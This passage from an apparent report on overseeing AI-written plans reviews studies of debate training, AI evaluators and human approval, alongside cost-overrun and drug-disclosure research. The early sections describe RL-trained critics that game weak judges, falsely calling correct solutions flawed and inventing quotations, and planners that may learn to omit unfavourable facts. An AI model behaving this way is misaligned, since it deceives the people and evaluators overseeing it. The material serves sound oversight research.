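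Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a version of Qwen3-30B to propose and criticise solutions to easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate, whether or not it was. When it had two turns, it often agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly.

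Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising. A made-up example shows how a judge can be good enough to train a planner but far too unreliable to approve its plans. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's denunciations reduce these figures to 30% and 10%. The judge would still accept right solutions three times as often as wrong ones, so training would still reward the solver for getting better at mathematics. But a council that used the same judge to approve plans would reject seven good plans out of ten.

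The two teams' results differ partly because they ran different experiments. According to the DeepMind paper, the model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems, so they had to handicap it by restricting its private reasoning. DeepMind used harder problems and short critiques. Wells and colleagues attribute their critic's behaviour to the rules of the debate, which gave it the last word and no incentive to be honest. They suggest penalising a critic when the solver can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

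DeepMind's tests with a weaker judge support letting the solver reply to the critic. The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference. Councillors who cannot follow the hydrology themselves probably have the most to gain from hearing the planner answer a critic.

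### When a critic improves the verdict

Developers can measure how accurate a judge's verdicts are before using them for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured judges' accuracy with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and the weaker one judged it. A critic could agree with the proposer, so neither had to defend a position it had assessed as wrong.

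When the judges made mistakes, they usually endorsed a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. The researchers tested each of the five pairs under four procedures, with and without a critic and with and without later speeches. In 14 of the 20 combinations, wrong endorsements made up at least 70% of errors. When Gemini 3 Flash judged puzzle solutions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had defended without opposition, it endorsed a wrong answer in 18.3% of cases and rejected a right one in 0.8%. With a critic, these figures fell to 8.3% and zero.

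An AI evaluator with the same tendency would put bad plans on the council's shortlist more often than it left good ones off. If developers also trained planners on its verdicts, the training would reward flawed plans.

Debate clearly improved the verdicts over consultancy in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two. The three pairs that improved were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the other two pairs, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking.

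In one failure, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The critic pointed this out, but the judge replied with a table incorrectly stating that the program handled zero as a special case, and it approved the program with 99% confidence. Similarly, a critic that mentions arsenic would not help if the evaluator assumed that the wells budget already covered treatment.

The critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit. In the three successful pairs, removing the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. A second independent adviser arguing for its own answer was not an adequate substitute for the critic. Better judges needed the critic less, and in one pair upgrading the judge cut debate's advantage from 14 percentage points to 3. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version of the work,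 added a mathematics task and again concluded that the judge must be capable enough to benefit from debate.

### AI evaluators that shortlist plans

An open agency may generate far more plans than people can read, so AI evaluators may choose the few that reach the council. Wording can influence these evaluators too. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested this on AI agents that choose software tools from descriptions written by the tools' providers. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models each read a request and two descriptions, then had to pick one tool.

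Adding four kinds of empty praise to a tool's description, such as calling it world-class or popular, raised how often the models chose it by about 43 percentage points. A checkable fact about the tool's performance helped no more than a single superlative. When the two descriptions were identical, the models favoured the first by about 72 points. Other models also strongly preferred one position, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. Varying the order of the plans would guard against this, as it would with human readers.

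Praise had the most harmful effect when a tool's weakness was numerical, such as a capacity too small for the task. In those cases, it raised the smaller model's choice of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and the other model's from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised. The worst cases seemed to require converting units or noticing a small shortfall. For example, when the smaller model had to choose between tools with limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes for a 300-megabyte file, it chose the 5-megabyte tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

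Many plans state their capacity in numbers. If a town needs nine million litres of water a day and a plan would supply 70 litres a second, the evaluator has to work out that this is only about six million litres a day. An enthusiastic description might make the evaluator less likely to do this calculation.

Wang also tried disclosure in an exploratory experiment with five models. When the promoted tool was labeled "Sponsored", four of them chose it less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points, but DeepSeek-V3's rate fell by only 3. A general warning that some tools came from commercial partners affected only Claude, by 12 points. Labels seem to have worked better on these models than on the people who chose books with a promotional chatbot, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

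A label can steer an evaluator away from a promoted tool when the alternative has no label. In an open agency, every planner may be promoting its own plan, and labeling them all would not help the evaluator choose. Labels would be more useful for showing which planners stand to profit from construction or which have been rewarded for winning approval.

An earlier experiment suggests that AI choosers can be easier to influence than people. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game that people had already played, in which players chose among baskets of prizes and could pay to see what was in them. The models were much more susceptible than people to default options and suggestions. These models are now old, and their susceptibility sometimes helped them. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it usually raised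 their earnings. Whether following suggestions helps an evaluator depends on who makes them.

### From mathematics to plans

In the mathematics experiments, the answer key showed that a judge had started to fail. Someone who trains a planner on approvals has no such key, because a water scheme's results may take ten years to appear and nobody learns how the rejected schemes would have turned out.

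A mathematics problem also contains, in principle, everything a judge needs to check the solution, whereas a plan depends on measurements, prices and forecasts that its reader may not have. Plans are in this way closer to the questions in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the reward model lacked the passage they were about. DeepMind's researchers expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can expose hidden assumptions in long-term plans, but they have not tested this.

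A flawed definition of a right answer can distort these experiments. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks after earlier debates on it had produced strange results. They found flaws in 57% of the tasks, often because the instructions had more than one reasonable reading. The debates rewarded critics for finding mistakes in the tests, since a critic could correctly predict that a sensible program would fail a faulty test. A council's request for a "secure supply" is at least as ambiguous, and a critic could win by choosing a reading that the plan doesn't satisfy.

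Persuasive tricks may carry over to plans more easily than mathematical skill does. When DeepMind's researchers trained the solver on a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge extended to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses whatever the question, while different kinds of problem require different mathematics. A planner trained on checkable tasks could therefore use the same persuasive tricks in a plan for the council's reservoir without having learned much that is relevant to it.

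The DeepMind team proposes studying tasks without clear answers by using a more powerful AI model's judgments in place of known correct answers. That model might share the judge's weaknesses, and it would still be assessing whether answers are right. None of these experiments measured whether a system learned to omit true facts that would change a decision.

Researchers could test whether a planner learns to leave out unfavourable facts, even if they don't know which plan is best. They could give the planner a file of data for each imaginary town, including one fact that clearly counts against its plan, such as arsenic in the groundwater. They would then train it on an evaluator's approvals and record how often its reports mentioned that fact. If it mentioned the fact less often as approval rose, it would be learning to report selectively. They could repeat the training with a critic that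 had the same file to see whether criticism prevents this, then remove the critic to see whether the planner still discloses the fact. The last test matters because DeepMind's method keeps only the solver's first answer when people use the system, with no critic present.

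## Records of people approving plans: public projects and AI agents

Engineers and officials competed for approval long before AI systems wrote plans, and records of public projects show what their promoters promised and what happened. Unlike most experiments, these records cover decisions with real money at stake. But nobody controlled what the approvers read, so it is harder to tell why they decided as they did.

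### Cost estimates that win approval

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. They used the estimate available when decision-makers chose to build, and adjusted for inflation. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

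Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that honest mistakes should overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and should shrink as forecasting methods improve. Instead, most estimates were too low, and the errors had not shrunk in 70 years. Optimism could explain the low estimates, but the researchers doubted that a whole profession would stay optimistic for so long without learning. A low estimate also helps a project win approval, and forecasters were seldom penalized for being wrong. The researchers concluded that lying explained the pattern best, but they did not call this final proof because they had no direct evidence of the forecasters' intentions.

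Some evidence of intentions came from Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar who had interviewed people involved in transit projects. One planner told him about repeatedly lowering a project's cost estimates and raising its passenger forecasts to satisfy a local politician. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

An estimate can also be too low because of what it leaves out. In its 1987 prospectus, the company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, promoters also leave out safety or environmental work that they will have to add later, because a project is more likely to go ahead without it. The wells planner does the same when it omits arsenic treatment. The 28% average would not include such a cost, because the study counted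 only construction costs up to completion and the treatment would start in the tenth year.

Competition did not necessarily correct the estimates. American cities competed for a limited pool of federal transit grants, which gave each city a reason to make its own project look cheap. In the formal models, rivals reveal the truth when they have the same facts and can prove them, but a city may know little about the ground under another city's proposed tunnel. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculated that roads overran less because American states received most highway money by formula rather than having to compete for it, but they had not tested this.

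Honest errors can also produce a one-sided record if approvers favour cheap plans. Suppose three schemes would each cost £30 million, and each planner's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If a council picks the scheme with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be too low unless all three are too high, so the project will overrun seven times out of eight (88%). If the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20%, the average overrun is about 25%. Both figures are close to those for the transport projects, even though the planners in this example are honest.

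This is another case of regressional Goodhart, with selection for a low price instead of high approval. It probably explains only part of the record, because governments seldom choose among equally good schemes on price alone, and it cannot account for planners who admit to changing their figures. But it makes one-sided errors weaker evidence of lying. It also means that a council should expect overruns even from honest AI planners, especially if it compares many proposals.

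### The dispute over baselines and causes

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, rejected the study's methods and conclusions. They argued that measuring overruns from the decision to build could inflate them, and preferred to measure from the budget at the time of contracting. They attributed overruns mainly to complexity and changes in project scope. They also objected that the sample was unrepresentative and that the study presented a false choice between error and lying.

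The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured overrun. Suppose the council approves the wells at £25 million, signs contracts for £30 million after the detailed design, and finally pays £31.5 million. The overrun is 26% from the council's decision but only 5% from the contract. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, the reply by Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), agreed that the contract is the right baseline for judging contractors. Judging whether decision-makers were well informed requires the figure they had when they decided. That is also the relevant figure for an approver of AI plans, who may never see a contract.

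The critics had cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which reported that most Australian transport projects finished close to their announced costs. Only 34% of the projects in its larger set overran. The reply pointed out that the institute had measured mainly from the award of contracts and had removed 56 projects with especially large overruns. In a smaller set the institute had collected itself, 65% overran. An earlier study by Love had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects, even though it measured from the contract.

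Flyvbjerg and colleagues had themselves called their original sample unrepresentative in 2002. They argued that it probably understated the problem, because managers of badly run projects have a reason to withhold data. They also argued that later work with as many as 2,062 projects had confirmed the results.

The dispute over causes is harder to settle. The original paper mentioned a light railway in Los Angeles whose costs rose partly because it gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences. Part of an overrun like this pays for a better project. According to the reply, the underestimate is still the root cause, because planners know such changes are common and fail to allow for them. That failure is a good reason to distrust their estimates, but it does not show whether planners deceived others or themselves.

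The reply treats optimism and deception as complementary explanations, although the 2002 paper had rejected optimism as a primary cause. It cites interviews as evidence of deception, including one with a planner who said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) then attacked the optimism explanation, known as the "planning fallacy": people's tendency to underestimate the cost and duration of their own plans. They argued that the data behind it rest on artefacts of method.

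For an approver, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Both accept that final costs often exceed early budgets, and a council can allow for that without deciding why, for instance by using forecasts based on similar past projects. The cause matters more for preventing low estimates. Penalties may deter a planner who knows the real cost, but they can't give an optimistic planner that knowledge. An AI planner trained on successful human proposals might copy their low estimates without sharing the writers' motives or optimism.

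### School budgets and the fallback

Votes on school budgets in Oregon provide evidence about the effect of limiting voters' options. School officials proposed a budget that voters could only accept or reject, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model of an agenda setter. If voters rejected every proposal, the state constitution set a fallback budget, which in many districts was too small to run the schools. Some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months.

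*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) analysed 111 districts that voted in 1971. Voters approved the first proposal in 69 districts, the second in 25, the third in 13 and the fourth in 4. Officials who are unsure who will vote have a reason to ask for a lot at first and lower the request after each defeat, so voters who reject a proposal may get a smaller budget.

Earlier studies by the same researchers found that the fallback influenced spending, as the model predicts. Officials' power to use it as a threat was greatest when it was too low to keep the schools open. Below that point, lowering the fallback further made no difference in their model, since the schools would close either way. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* found the same tactic in Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, when large districts used inadequate fallbacks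 to get more spending than voters wanted.

Voters also seemed unaware of much of the state aid their districts received. The fallback included this aid, so they thought rejection would leave the schools with less money than it really would. Ladha and colleagues estimated that this ignorance led to substantially higher spending. If an approver underestimates the fallback, a planner could likewise benefit by not correcting the mistake.

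They found no sign that officials learned from the results of failed votes. An AI planner with a record of every vote might learn more, and could lower its next request by only as much as it needed to win approval.

These results depend on a statistical model that uses factors such as household income and the tax price of school spending to estimate what voters wanted. A change in Oregon law offers a more direct test. From 1987, a "safety net" gave school districts a fallback budget at least equal to the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

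The safety net worked without anyone having to notice a misleading claim. A council could protect itself similarly by guaranteeing money for its present water system before asking for plans. The wells planner could still exaggerate the danger of rejection, but the council would know that voting against the wells would not leave the town without water.

### Approving plans from AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by using software tools, and some show the user a plan before they begin. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people worked with such an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those available now. Each participant worked through six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight.

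The researchers divided participants into four groups by whether they could edit the agent's plan and whether they could correct its actions as it worked. Those who couldn't correct the agent only watched the result. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers judged three of the original plans flawed and three good.

The table combines the two groups that could not edit the plans, 127 people in total. The percentages are calculated from the rates reported for each group.

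| Task | Original plan | Users who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 43% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 92% |
| Book flights | Good | 86% | 94% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 15% |

On average, users trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, so an observer could infer almost nothing about a plan's quality from whether users trusted it. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear and logical structure made them look plausible even when they were wrong. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

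The credit card plan usually worked despite being flawed, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake. The currency plan always failed because it put two transactions into one step, and the agent, which could perform only one action per step, left one out. Most people still trusted this plan, although the tutorial had explained the limit.

Letting people edit the plans helped little. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but made the good plans worse on average. On the alarm task, results were correct for 75% to 82% of people who could edit the plan and 89% to 95% of those who could not. A council that rewrites parts of a technical plan may also introduce mistakes, particularly if it does not know how the system carrying out the plan will interpret each step.

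About a third of the cases in which the plan had the top rating (235 of 717) still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in nearly all the rest it failed to produce a valid action. In the task involving a trip to Japan, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could intervene during execution got this task right in 22% to 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not.

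Misleading descriptions did not cause these failures. The failures show that approving a plan gives people limited control, and they support Drexler's proposal to carry out plans in small steps with separate monitoring. A newer agent would make fewer such errors, though people might also check it less carefully.

Users were most confident when they could change neither the plan nor its execution. Taking part required more effort and did not consistently improve accuracy. The overall success rate was 54% with full automation and 56% when users could intervene in both planning and execution. Choosing an arrangement by users' reported confidence would therefore have favored the one with the least human control.

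### Explanations and feedback

Trust followed quality more closely in a smaller study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used a language model, GPT-4o, and half of their plans were correct. Participants saw two plans from each planner and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

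Before learning whether the plan was correct, participants gave the search program an average trust rating of 5.7 on a seven-point scale and the basic language model 4.0. The plans were short enough to check by following each ball, and participants learned the answer after judging each plan from these two planners. Somebody who approves a water scheme can rarely check the plan step by step or find out soon afterwards whether it was correct. A council may wait years for the outcome, and by then it may be using a different planner.

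When the language model's plans came with explanations, participants judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 correctly, compared with 1.52 without explanations. The researchers wrote the explanations and stated in them whether the plan was right. Participants who got explanations read this before deciding, while the others were told only afterward. The gain is therefore little evidence about explanations that a planner writes to win approval, which would be unlikely to disclose that the plan was wrong. The explanations did not measurably change how much people trusted the planner.

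Another version let participants choose a step from which the model would rewrite its plan. Their trust in the planner rose slightly and their accuracy fell slightly, though both changes could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that being able to revise a plan may have made people assume the planner had corrected itself. If larger studies confirm this, a council that asks for revisions should check the new version as carefully as the first.

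### What an acceptance rate can show

Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask permission before actions such as deleting a file or installing a program. A company that operates one can count how often users approve. A high approval rate could mean that the agent makes sensible requests and users have learned to trust it, or that users have stopped reading the requests.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 would do harm. A careful user rejects those 50 and approves the rest, while a careless user rejects 50 at random and so approves about 47 of the harmful ones. Both users approve 95% of requests. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful and comparing how often each user approved harmful and harmless ones. In the study of everyday tasks, the equivalent figures for trust were both 87%, which resembles the careless user's pattern.

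There are good reasons to expect approvers to be inattentive. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated approval requests burden people, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it. They want designers to aim for appropriate reliance, where people depend on a system when it deserves it, rather than the highest possible acceptance. A user who has approved 200 harmless commands in a morning has little reason to study the next one. Inattention also makes manipulation less necessary, because a harmful request doesn't need persuasive wording if nobody reads it.

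Changes in the acceptance rate are just as ambiguous. If it rises from 85% to 95% after an update, the agent may be making better requests, or it may only be getting better at winning approval, like the models Wen and colleagues trained. Users may have grown tired, or the company may have stopped asking about the actions users refused most often. A company could learn more by having experts review a random sample of approved requests, or by inserting harmless test requests that an attentive user should refuse.

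An acceptance rate also doesn't measure what an agent did to obtain approval. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept a change. A log of only the maintainer's decision would not include such an attempt, so a company that wants to study persuasion also has to keep the messages.

Even complete records do not show what the same people would have chosen from a neutral description. Suppose the council picks the £25 million wells because it values their reliability, and they finally cost £32 million. With the same 28% overrun, the £22 million mains repair would have cost about £28 million, and the council might still have preferred the wells. The size of the overrun is therefore not enough to determine whether the low estimate changed the decision, and nobody learns the final cost of a scheme that was not built. Oregon's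 safety net changed what happened after a rejection, but officials could still describe their budgets as they liked. In the study of everyday tasks, the researchers knew which plans were flawed, but every participant started from the same wording.

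## Trials of rules for how a plan must be presented

A council could set rules for how its planners present their plans. Evidence on such rules comes mostly from medicine, where drug companies also describe their own products to the people who decide whether to use them. In randomised trials, researchers have given people different descriptions of the same product or study.

### Fixed templates

A template lists the facts that every plan must state, so a planner can no longer leave any of them out. One well-tested example is the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares outcomes for patients who took a drug with outcomes for those who did not. Its inventors, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), explain in *The Drug Facts Box* that advertisements seldom give these figures. Only 13% of the magazine advertisements they had examined contained any data on benefits.

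They and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of the box in 2009. In the first, 231 people compared advertisements for two heartburn drugs with invented names but real data. Of those who also saw the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the standard list of risks and side effects. Wiencke reports in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* that 70% of those with the boxes and 8% of those with the standard list recognised this drug as "a lot more effective". In the second trial, 72% of people with the box and 9% of those without it correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

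The people without boxes had no figures on benefits, so these trials tested the table and the extra information together. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, tested the format alone. They gave 2,305 people in Britain information about antibiotics for ear infections or a flu vaccine, with the same facts presented in a table or as text. People who saw the table answered 79.6% of questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for the text. But the two groups were about as likely to recommend the treatment (63.4% with the table and 61.3% with the text).

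The table made the facts easier to understand, but participants in the heartburn trial probably chose better mostly because of the added figures. The information a council requires in its template therefore matters more than the template's layout.

A planner can answer every question on a template truthfully and still mislead the council if they are the wrong questions. If the template has a line for construction costs but none for later costs, the planner can leave out the cost of the arsenic treatment. If it has a line for the water supply but doesn't specify the time of year, the planner can give the yearly average instead of the supply in a dry August.

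The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this difficulty when Congress asked it to consider standard boxes for drug advertising. In its *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, one adviser asks whether to select risks for the box by their severity, size, certainty or duration. FDA medical officers who volunteered to draft boxes had trouble with drugs with several uses or many trials. Summarising only the largest or latest trial could give a skewed picture, so the agency decided against requiring one format for all drugs. It accepted that a box might work for a drug with a single use and straightforward data.

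A water scheme is more like the complicated drugs, for which Schwartz and Woloshin's solution was a handbook of rules on choosing and presenting the data. A council could publish similar rules before it asks for plans, so that people could at least challenge the rules.

### Stating both gains and losses

To prevent one-sided framing, a council could require planners to state each result both ways, such as that the wells will meet demand in nineteen summers out of twenty and fall short in one. The FDA tested this kind of rule on 2,000 people with chronic pain, using advertisements for an invented drug. Some gave only the number of patients who improved, such as 55, while others added that 45 did not.

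People who saw both the favourable and the unfavourable number thought the drug less effective than people who saw only the favourable one, and fewer of them remembered how patients had done on a placebo, a dummy treatment. The FDA concluded that the evidence did not support giving both numbers. The poorer recall is a drawback, but the lower opinion of the drug may not be, because the favourable number alone may have made the drug look better than it was. We cannot tell which group judged the drug more accurately without knowing what a well-informed person would have thought of it.

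A planner can also comply with this rule while choosing a flattering comparison. Schwartz and Woloshin describe an advertisement claiming that the drug Lipitor cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". Over four years, the risk was 1.5% with the drug and 2.8% without it, a difference of only 1.3 percentage points. Suppose the wells would leave the town short of water in one summer out of twenty, and repaired mains would do so in three. The wells planner could then advertise two-thirds fewer shortages. It could satisfy the rule by adding that a third of the shortages would remain, but the council still wouldn't know how rare shortages are. The council should require the actual numbers for every plan, over the same period.

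The rules also need to cover graphs. Two journal articles about the antipsychotic Abilify made the drug's benefit look larger with graphs that showed only a small part of the scale, such as 10 points out of 60.

### Compulsory alternatives and random order

A planner has less control over which options approvers see if it must present every proposal beside specified alternatives, including doing nothing. The placebo group plays a similar role in drug trials. About 40% of people in the FDA's painkiller study could report the placebo results when the advertisement included them, compared with under 2% when it did not. People who saw a large difference between the drug and the placebo also rated the drug as more beneficial than those who saw a small difference, so they were using the comparison.

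Such a comparison can count strongly against a drug. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces a facts box for aducanumab. The drug's two main trials, analysed together, showed no meaningful benefit over a placebo for memory, reasoning or functioning. The box also gives figures for serious harms, including brain swelling or bleeding.

A drug company cannot easily make the placebo group look worse, because researchers measure what happens to it. But the effects of the town doing nothing can only be forecast, and if the wells planner writes the forecast, it can exaggerate the shortages. It can also include a mains repair as an alternative but design it badly, or describe it as flatly as the promotional chatbots described the books they were not promoting. The council's own engineers could write the forecast instead, and a rival planner could design the mains repair.

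Random order prevents a planner from securing the most favourable position on the list. But if all the councillors receive the same random order, one plan still gets any advantage that position brings. Three plans have six possible orders, so a council of twelve could give each order to two members. Varying the order matters most when AI evaluators make the shortlist, because order strongly influenced some of them but had little effect on people choosing books. It does not reduce the influence of a description that persuades readers wherever it appears on the list.

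### Length limits

A length limit stops a planner from overwhelming approvers with detail or giving its favoured plan far more space than the others. Word limits also stabilised the training of AI critics. But a limit lets the planner choose what to cut, so it is safer alongside a template that specifies the most important facts to include.

Short documents can also omit explanations that people need to understand the numbers. Schwartz and Woloshin tested the effect of such explanations in a trial with 2,944 people. In one part, people chose between a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks and another that had been shown only to lower cholesterol. With a brief explanation of why this difference matters, 71% chose the first drug, compared with 59% without it. An explanation that the safety of new drugs is uncertain raised the share choosing an older, equally effective drug over a new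 one from 34% to 53%.

These explanations were general warnings, so they did not have to come from the companies selling the drugs. A council could have its engineers write similar notes for every water plan, such as a reminder that a few weeks of pumping in spring are weak evidence of a well's yield in a dry summer.

### Neutral rewriting

A council could have a separate system rewrite the planner's text in neutral language instead of restricting what the planner writes. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether rewriting changes how experts interpret research. They selected published cancer trials that found no statistically significant benefit on their main measure but whose abstracts made the treatment sound better than the results justified. They rewrote the abstracts without this spin.

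Three hundred clinicians, including authors of trial reports, each read one abstract in either its original or its rewritten form. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the original rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, perhaps because they sensed that something was wrong with it, but they still rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35).

This is close to the comparison needed to test planners, and it suggests that expertise does not fully protect an approver. But the effect was modest, and the clinicians rated the treatment instead of deciding whether to use it. Such tests are rare. The systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* found that only 2 of 35 reports on spin had examined its effect on readers.

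People rewrote the cancer abstracts, but an AI rewriter might introduce its own slant, as the models that summarised product reviews sometimes did. A planner could also move its slant from the wording to the choice of facts. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* gives the example of researchers who emphasise secondary results or particular subgroups when their main result is disappointing. A planner could likewise report at length on the two test boreholes that flowed well and mention the third only briefly. A rewriter that works sentence by sentence would make the wording neutral but leave this imbalance in place.

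A planner with access to the rewriter can run many drafts through it and submit the one that still looks best. The council could reduce this risk by keeping the rewriter private and giving it the borehole data as well as the report. The council should also let planners see the final version, because a rewriter that softens every strong statement might make a real emergency look like a minor concern.

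### Access to the sources

If planners must hand over their data, other people can find what their reports leave out, as the FDA's reviews of new drugs show. Drug companies write the labels and the FDA approves them, but its reviewers work from the full trial data. According to Schwartz and Woloshin, the label for the cancer drug Zometa warned that an unapproved double dose damaged the kidneys, but did not mention that mortality at that dose was 33%, compared with 19% at the approved dose. For a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept, the label gave no indication that the FDA's medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against approval.

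The reviews are public, but Schwartz and Woloshin call them practically inaccessible because they are typically hundreds of pages long, poorly organised and weakly summarised. A planner could comply with an access rule by delivering 4,000 pages with the arsenic results somewhere in the middle. It could also avoid testing for arsenic, so that it would have no results to disclose.

Access to the data is more useful to a rival planner or an AI monitor, which can read all of it, than to a busy councillor. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) found that AI monitors were generally good at recognising slanted communication on factual questions when they had the source material, but not without it. The council should therefore collect the data before the planner writes its report, and let an independent engineer decide which tests to run.

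### Replacing the planner's estimate

Reference class forecasting uses the record of similar projects to replace or correct a planner's own estimate. Park (2021) describes three steps in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution.

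Suppose the council finds ten completed well schemes. One finished 5% under budget and one on budget, while the others overran by 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 100%. The median overrun is 20%, so the council raises the planner's £25 million estimate to £30 million. If it wants an increase that would have covered eight of the ten schemes, it adds 40% and budgets £35 million.

Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park compared 39 large transport projects approved after that with an earlier government study of 50 large public projects. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had not used the method. The British budgets were supposed to be sufficient for half the projects, and 62% stayed within budget. The American budgets were supposed to be sufficient for 70%, but only 53% stayed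 within budget.

The before-and-after comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The earlier study was not limited to transport, and Park measured costs only from the end of the design stage, when much of the usual increase has already happened. Projects cancelled before completion were also missing. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* concludes instead that the method does not make estimates more accurate. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, also see unresolved questions about its validity.

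Even in Park's data, the method corrected the average much better than it predicted individual projects. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. A council that builds one water scheme could still badly misjudge the cost, although it would no longer expect to err in the same direction every time.

The method was originally a remedy for optimism, and experts disagree about whether it also works on deliberate underestimates. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of the errors. Kahneman told Park that it should help with both, as long as independent agencies checked the estimates.

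Independence matters because a planner can adapt to the correction. If it knows that the council adds 20% to every estimate for wells, it can submit £20.8 million so that the corrected figure is still £25 million. If it chooses the comparison group, it can exclude the three worst of the ten schemes by arguing that their geology was unusual. The median overrun among the remaining seven is only 10%, which reduces the forecast to £27.5 million. The council can prevent the first problem by forecasting from what comparable wells actually cost instead of from the planner's estimate, and the second by choosing the comparison group before it sees any plans.

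A generous budget has its own danger, since people may spend the extra money because it is available. The method also covers only what past records contain, and those records may not include later costs such as arsenic treatment.

### Letting approvers explore the plans

The rules so far improve how planners describe a fixed set of plans. Another approach lets approvers ask what else is possible. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 131 people who planned a family's afternoon. The afternoon was too short for all 19 possible goals, such as shopping or taking the children to a match. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus for getting close to the best possible total of 27.

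Participants chose some goals, and a conventional planning program checked whether the goals were compatible. Participants could then ask why a goal was impossible or what they would have to give up to achieve it. One group asked a chatbot in ordinary language, while the other chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from simple templates. The chatbot's language model only translated the questions and answers. Neither it nor the planning program was given the number of points each goal was worth, so they could not recommend a plan.

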